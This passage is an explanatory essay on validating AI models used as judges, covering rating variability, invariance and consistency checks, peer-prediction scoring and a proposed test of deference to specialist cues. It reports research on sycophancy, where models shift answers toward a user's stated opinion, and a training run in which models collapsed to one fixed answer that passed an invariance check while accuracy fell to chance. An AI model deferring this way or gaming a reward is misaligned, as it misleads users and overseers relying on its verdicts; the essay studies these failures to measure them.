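Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks, covering properties such as toxicity, relevance, fluency and factual consistency. The judges were used to decide which outputs to suppress and to estimate how common a property is. Judges chosen by conventional agreement performed up to 31% worse than those chosen by multiple-answer ratings. The first version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025), reported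 a maximum of 34%, based on five models and one set of online comments.

A later draft, which tested eight models including GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, shows how the loss arises. The researchers ran each judge ten times per item and asked for both kinds of rating. When a judge rated a summary as not fluent, the chance that it would also accept "fluent" ranged from 10% to 53% across judges. On this task, GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked best on one measure based on forced choices, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the least biased estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo instead added 28 percentage points of error to that estimate.

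However, the datasets contained no multiple-answer ratings from people. Guerdan and colleagues assumed various rates at which people who chose the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one, and took the range of rates from the judges. The results therefore show how much harm a bad choice of measure could do if people resembled the judges in this respect. Measuring the actual harm requires collecting multiple-answer ratings from people. This need not take many ratings, since the draft's method did almost as well with both kinds of rating on only 100 items as with full knowledge of how people chose.

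In the 2024 paper that introduced the Cheesehead example, Guerdan and colleagues proposed counting a model's answer as correct if it matches any answer that a reasonable reading of the question supports. Suppose a model matches the majority label on 80 of 100 items, and a sample suggests that 15 of the 100 have two correct answers. If the labels contain no mistakes, the model's true accuracy is between 80% and 95%, depending on how many of those 15 are among its 20 mismatches. If researchers identify the 15 items and find that six of them are among the mismatches, the upper limit falls to 86%.

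This scoring rule is fair to a model that picks one defensible answer, but it can't show whether a cue influenced that answer. If a judge called the Cheesehead sentence derogatory when told that a specialist considers it derogatory, and harmless when told that a specialist considers it harmless, both answers would be scored as correct.

### Repeating a rating

Many systems ask a judge to score a single response without a reference answer or a second response for comparison. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had 12 judges score responses to 5,000 prompts, ten times each. The most consistent judges gave a response their most common score for it 70% to 80% of the time, and the least consistent did so 40% to 50% of the time. A judge picking at random among three scores would average 49% over ten runs. Haldar and Hockenmaier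 (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, also found that judges' scores for the same response differ between runs.

The scores also bunched near the top of the scale. On a ten-point scale, Qwen2.5 70B gave average scores between 7 and 8 even to responses that a dataset marked as the worse of two. On a five-point scale, Llama 3 70B scored the better response higher in 50.1% of pairs and at least as high in 92.6%, so about 42% of pairs were ties. A ten-point scale reduced the ties to about 27%.

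Girrbach and colleagues recommend reading the probability that a judge gives to each possible score and averaging the scores, weighted by those probabilities. A judge that gives 50% each to 7 and 8 scores the response 7.5 every time. This method improved average accuracy on pairwise tests by up to five percentage points, and it would let researchers measure a cue's effect, such as a drop from 7.5 to 7.1, without hundreds of repetitions. But a judge split evenly between 4 and 10 gets the same average as one that puts all its probability on 7, so researchers should keep the whole distribution on contested questions.

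*LLMs Judging LLMs* (May 2026) points out that using a judge without reference scores accounts for random variation in its answers but ignores uncertainty about its quality. The lack of a reference answer doesn't always mean that people disagree. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 model responses, and the average correlation between pairs of raters was 0.967. When raters agree this closely, human disagreement can explain little of the difference between their ratings and a judge's.

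### Swapped cues and contradictions

Researchers can find some errors without human ratings by using invariance tests, which check whether a verdict stays the same when something irrelevant changes. The label-swap test on dated texts is one example.

Passing such a test proves little, because a judge that answers "no" to everything never changes its verdict. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) reports this problem in small models trained to resist users' opinions. In two training runs, the model began giving the same answer to every question. Its answers then almost never depended on the user's opinion, which looked like success until the researchers saw that its accuracy on true-or-false questions had dropped to about 50%. Contested questions have no reference answers, so measuring accuracy on them could not reveal the problem. An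 invariance test should therefore include some items whose answers clearly differ, such as an obvious slur and an obvious compliment. A judge that ignores both lawyers in a legal dispute can also look independent, because nothing they say changes its verdict.

Logical checks test whether a judge's answers can all be right. If a judge prefers story A to B, B to C, and C to A, no ranking by overall quality fits its verdicts. If it gives a 70% chance that most readers would find a sentence derogatory and, in a separate conversation, a 60% chance that most would not, the two add up to 130% when they should total at most 100%. Atwell and colleagues ran a more elaborate check of this kind by comparing a model's beliefs with Bayes' rule.

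A contradiction proves that there is an error but doesn't show which verdict is wrong. Any of the three story verdicts could be the mistake, since reversing any one would make the ranking consistent. The judge may also have applied a different standard each time, perhaps valuing plot in one comparison and style in another. Each verdict would then be defensible, and the error would be the change of standard. Removing contradictions doesn't ensure good judgment, since a judge that ranked stories by length would also be consistent.

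### Whose opinions count?

Comparing a judge with the distribution of human ratings requires a measure of the distance between two distributions. A common one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ h(a) ln[h(a)/j(a)]

where h(a) is the share of people who choose answer a, j(a) is the judge's share, and the sum runs over all answers. It is zero when the two match. Suppose people split 60–40 between "harmless" and "derogatory". A judge that splits 55–45 has a divergence of 0.005, and one that splits 95–5 has a divergence of 0.56, although both match the majority. Guerdan and colleagues found that this was often the best measure when only forced choices were available. It worked less well in the other direction, with h and j exchanged. It still can't distinguish the flexible group from the firm one, because their forced choices are identical.

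Matching the distribution is also an odd goal for a judge that has to make decisions. To match a 60–40 split perfectly, a moderation system would have to remove the same sentence 40% of the time. It would make more sense to ask the judge what share of people would call the sentence derogatory, compare that estimate with the ratings, and then apply a fixed rule.

The target also depends on who does the rating. Suppose 20% of American raters and 80% of Dutch raters consider the sentence derogatory. A panel that is 90% American and 10% Dutch would give 26%, and an evenly divided panel would give 50%. Neither figure is correct in general. A site with mostly Dutch users might reasonably want a different mix of raters, or give more weight to the people the word targets. As Guerdan and colleagues note, a distribution of ratings is a meaningful target only if the raters represent the people who will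 use the system and the ratings are free of error. Expected calibration error has the same problem.

### Rewarding answers that are surprisingly common

Peer-prediction methods score each person's answer by comparing it with other people's answers, without consulting a correct one. Dražen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, from 2004, asks each respondent for an answer and for a prediction of how everyone will answer. A respondent who gives answer k scores

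ln(x̄ₖ/ȳₖ) + Σ x̄ₐ ln(yₐ/x̄ₐ)

Here x̄ₐ is the share of respondents who give answer a, ȳₐ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, and yₐ is the respondent's own prediction. The first term is positive if the answer is more common than people predicted. The second term is zero if the respondent predicts the shares exactly and negative otherwise.

Suppose four of the ten raters call the Cheesehead sentence derogatory, and all ten predicted that 25% would. The answer "derogatory" scores ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47, while "harmless" scores ln(0.60/0.75) = −0.22. Everyone also loses 0.05 for the inaccurate prediction. The minority answer scores higher, so a rater who finds the sentence derogatory has no reason to switch to the majority answer.

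The guarantee that honest answers score best rests on several assumptions. Respondents must start with the same beliefs about how opinions are distributed and differ only in their private impressions, which must be independent samples from the true distribution. Each person's impression must change what they expect others to think. The group must be large, and respondents must try to maximise their scores and expect others to be honest. American and Dutch raters might violate the first assumption, because they start with different ideas of what "Cheesehead" usually means.

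Even if every assumption holds, the method encourages people to report what they believe, and those beliefs may be wrong. A group in which everyone reports the opposite of what they believe earns as much as an honest one.

Mytsyk and colleagues used this score as a training reward. They sampled 64 responses from a model to the same true-or-false question, with a user's opinion attached, and rewarded each response according to the other answers and predictions in the group. The responses come from one model reading one prompt, so they plausibly share the same starting beliefs. A response that follows the user regardless of what the model believes should then earn less on average than an honest one.

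On a test of 100 questions, the share of SmolLM3-3B's answers that changed when the user's opinion was added fell from 23% to 4%, and its accuracy with the opinion present rose from 80% to 93%. Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 4B showed no clear improvement, though Qwen3 had less room to improve because only 10% of its answers changed initially. Phi-3 Mini improved under one of two prompts, but it was also one of the models that had started giving the same answer to every question, and the researchers had to pick an earlier version of it by hand.

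It is also unclear why the reward worked on SmolLM3. Rewarding only the predictions, regardless of the answer, reduced sycophancy nearly as much. If the predictions favor honest answers while most responses in the group follow the user, the user's answer will be more common than predicted and earn a higher reward. Mytsyk and colleagues expected this to happen early in training, before the predictions became accurate, and sycophancy did rise temporarily in four of five runs.

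The researchers could tell that accuracy had improved because all of these questions had correct answers. On a contested question, the same training might make a model report its own view more faithfully, but it would also preserve any one-sidedness in that view.

### A test for one moderation task

No single method shows whether cues have more influence on contested questions, but researchers could combine several. For example, to study whether posts on a site with American and Dutch users are derogatory, they would recruit, say, 20 raters in the same proportions of Americans and Dutch as the site's users. Each rater would judge a large pool of posts twice, first choosing one answer and then selecting every answer they consider reasonable. For unclear posts, raters would answer again after reading a sentence about who wrote the post and to whom. Having raters judge a few posts again a week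 later would roughly show how often they make mistakes.

From the pool, the researchers would choose 40 posts of each of these types:

| Type of post | How people rate it |
|---|---|
| Settled | Nearly everyone accepts the same single answer |
| Missing information | Ratings are mixed, but people agree after reading the context |
| Vague standard | Most people accept both answers, even with the context |
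| Contested | Most people accept only one answer, but they disagree about which |

Half of the settled posts should be derogatory and half harmless, to expose a judge that always gives the same verdict.

The judge would then rate each of the 160 posts 50 times in new conversations without any cue, to measure its uncertainty. It would rate each post another 25 times with a note that a specialist in online abuse considers it derogatory, and 25 times with a note that the specialist considers it harmless. If the notes always contradicted the judge, we couldn't distinguish deference from a general tendency to change answers. As a control, the judge would rate each post in two more sets of 25, with a note that mentions one of the answers without attributing it to anyone. The test would need 24,000 verdicts.

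The effect of the specialist is the gap between the two directions. The table gives two invented examples.

| | Judge leans strongly | Judge evenly split |
|---|---|---|
| "Derogatory" with no cue | 90% | 50% |
| "Derogatory" when the specialist says so | 95.5% | 70% |
| "Derogatory" when the specialist says "harmless" | 79.4% | 30% |
| Gap in percentage points | 16 | 40 |
| Gap in log-odds | 1.69 | 1.69 |

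The specialist changes far more verdicts on the second post but has the same weight on both. Subtracting the gap in the control would separate the specialist's effect from the effect of seeing an answer in the prompt. The gap doesn't include the uncued verdicts, so chance variation in them can't create a false link between uncertainty and susceptibility. With 25 verdicts in each direction, the gap for a single post could easily be off by 14 percentage points, but the average over 40 posts would typically be off by about 2.

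To measure how much weight the specialist deserves, the researchers would need a question with an answer in the ratings, such as whether most of the site's users would accept "derogatory" as reasonable. They could have real specialists predict that answer for each post. Suppose the specialists are right about 85% of settled posts and 60% of contested ones, whichever answer is correct. The gap should be 2 × ln(0.85/0.15) = 3.47 on settled posts and 2 × ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.81 on contested ones. A judge with a gap of 1.69 on both would give the specialist about half the proper weight on settled posts and about twice the proper weight on contested ones. For a fair comparison, the judge would have to answer the same question about users and know how accurate the specialists are.

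A regression could then estimate how the gap in log-odds depends on the type of post and on the judge's own uncertainty. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes suitable Bayesian regression models, which use automated graders' scores and assess the graders at the same time. The most useful comparison would be between contested and settled posts on which the judge is equally uncertain. A larger gap on the contested posts would suggest that the judge gives cues more weight when people disagree, even at the same level of uncertainty. This comparison needs some settled posts on which the judge is uncertain and some contested posts on which it is confident, so the researchers should measure the judge's uncertainty before they choose the final posts.
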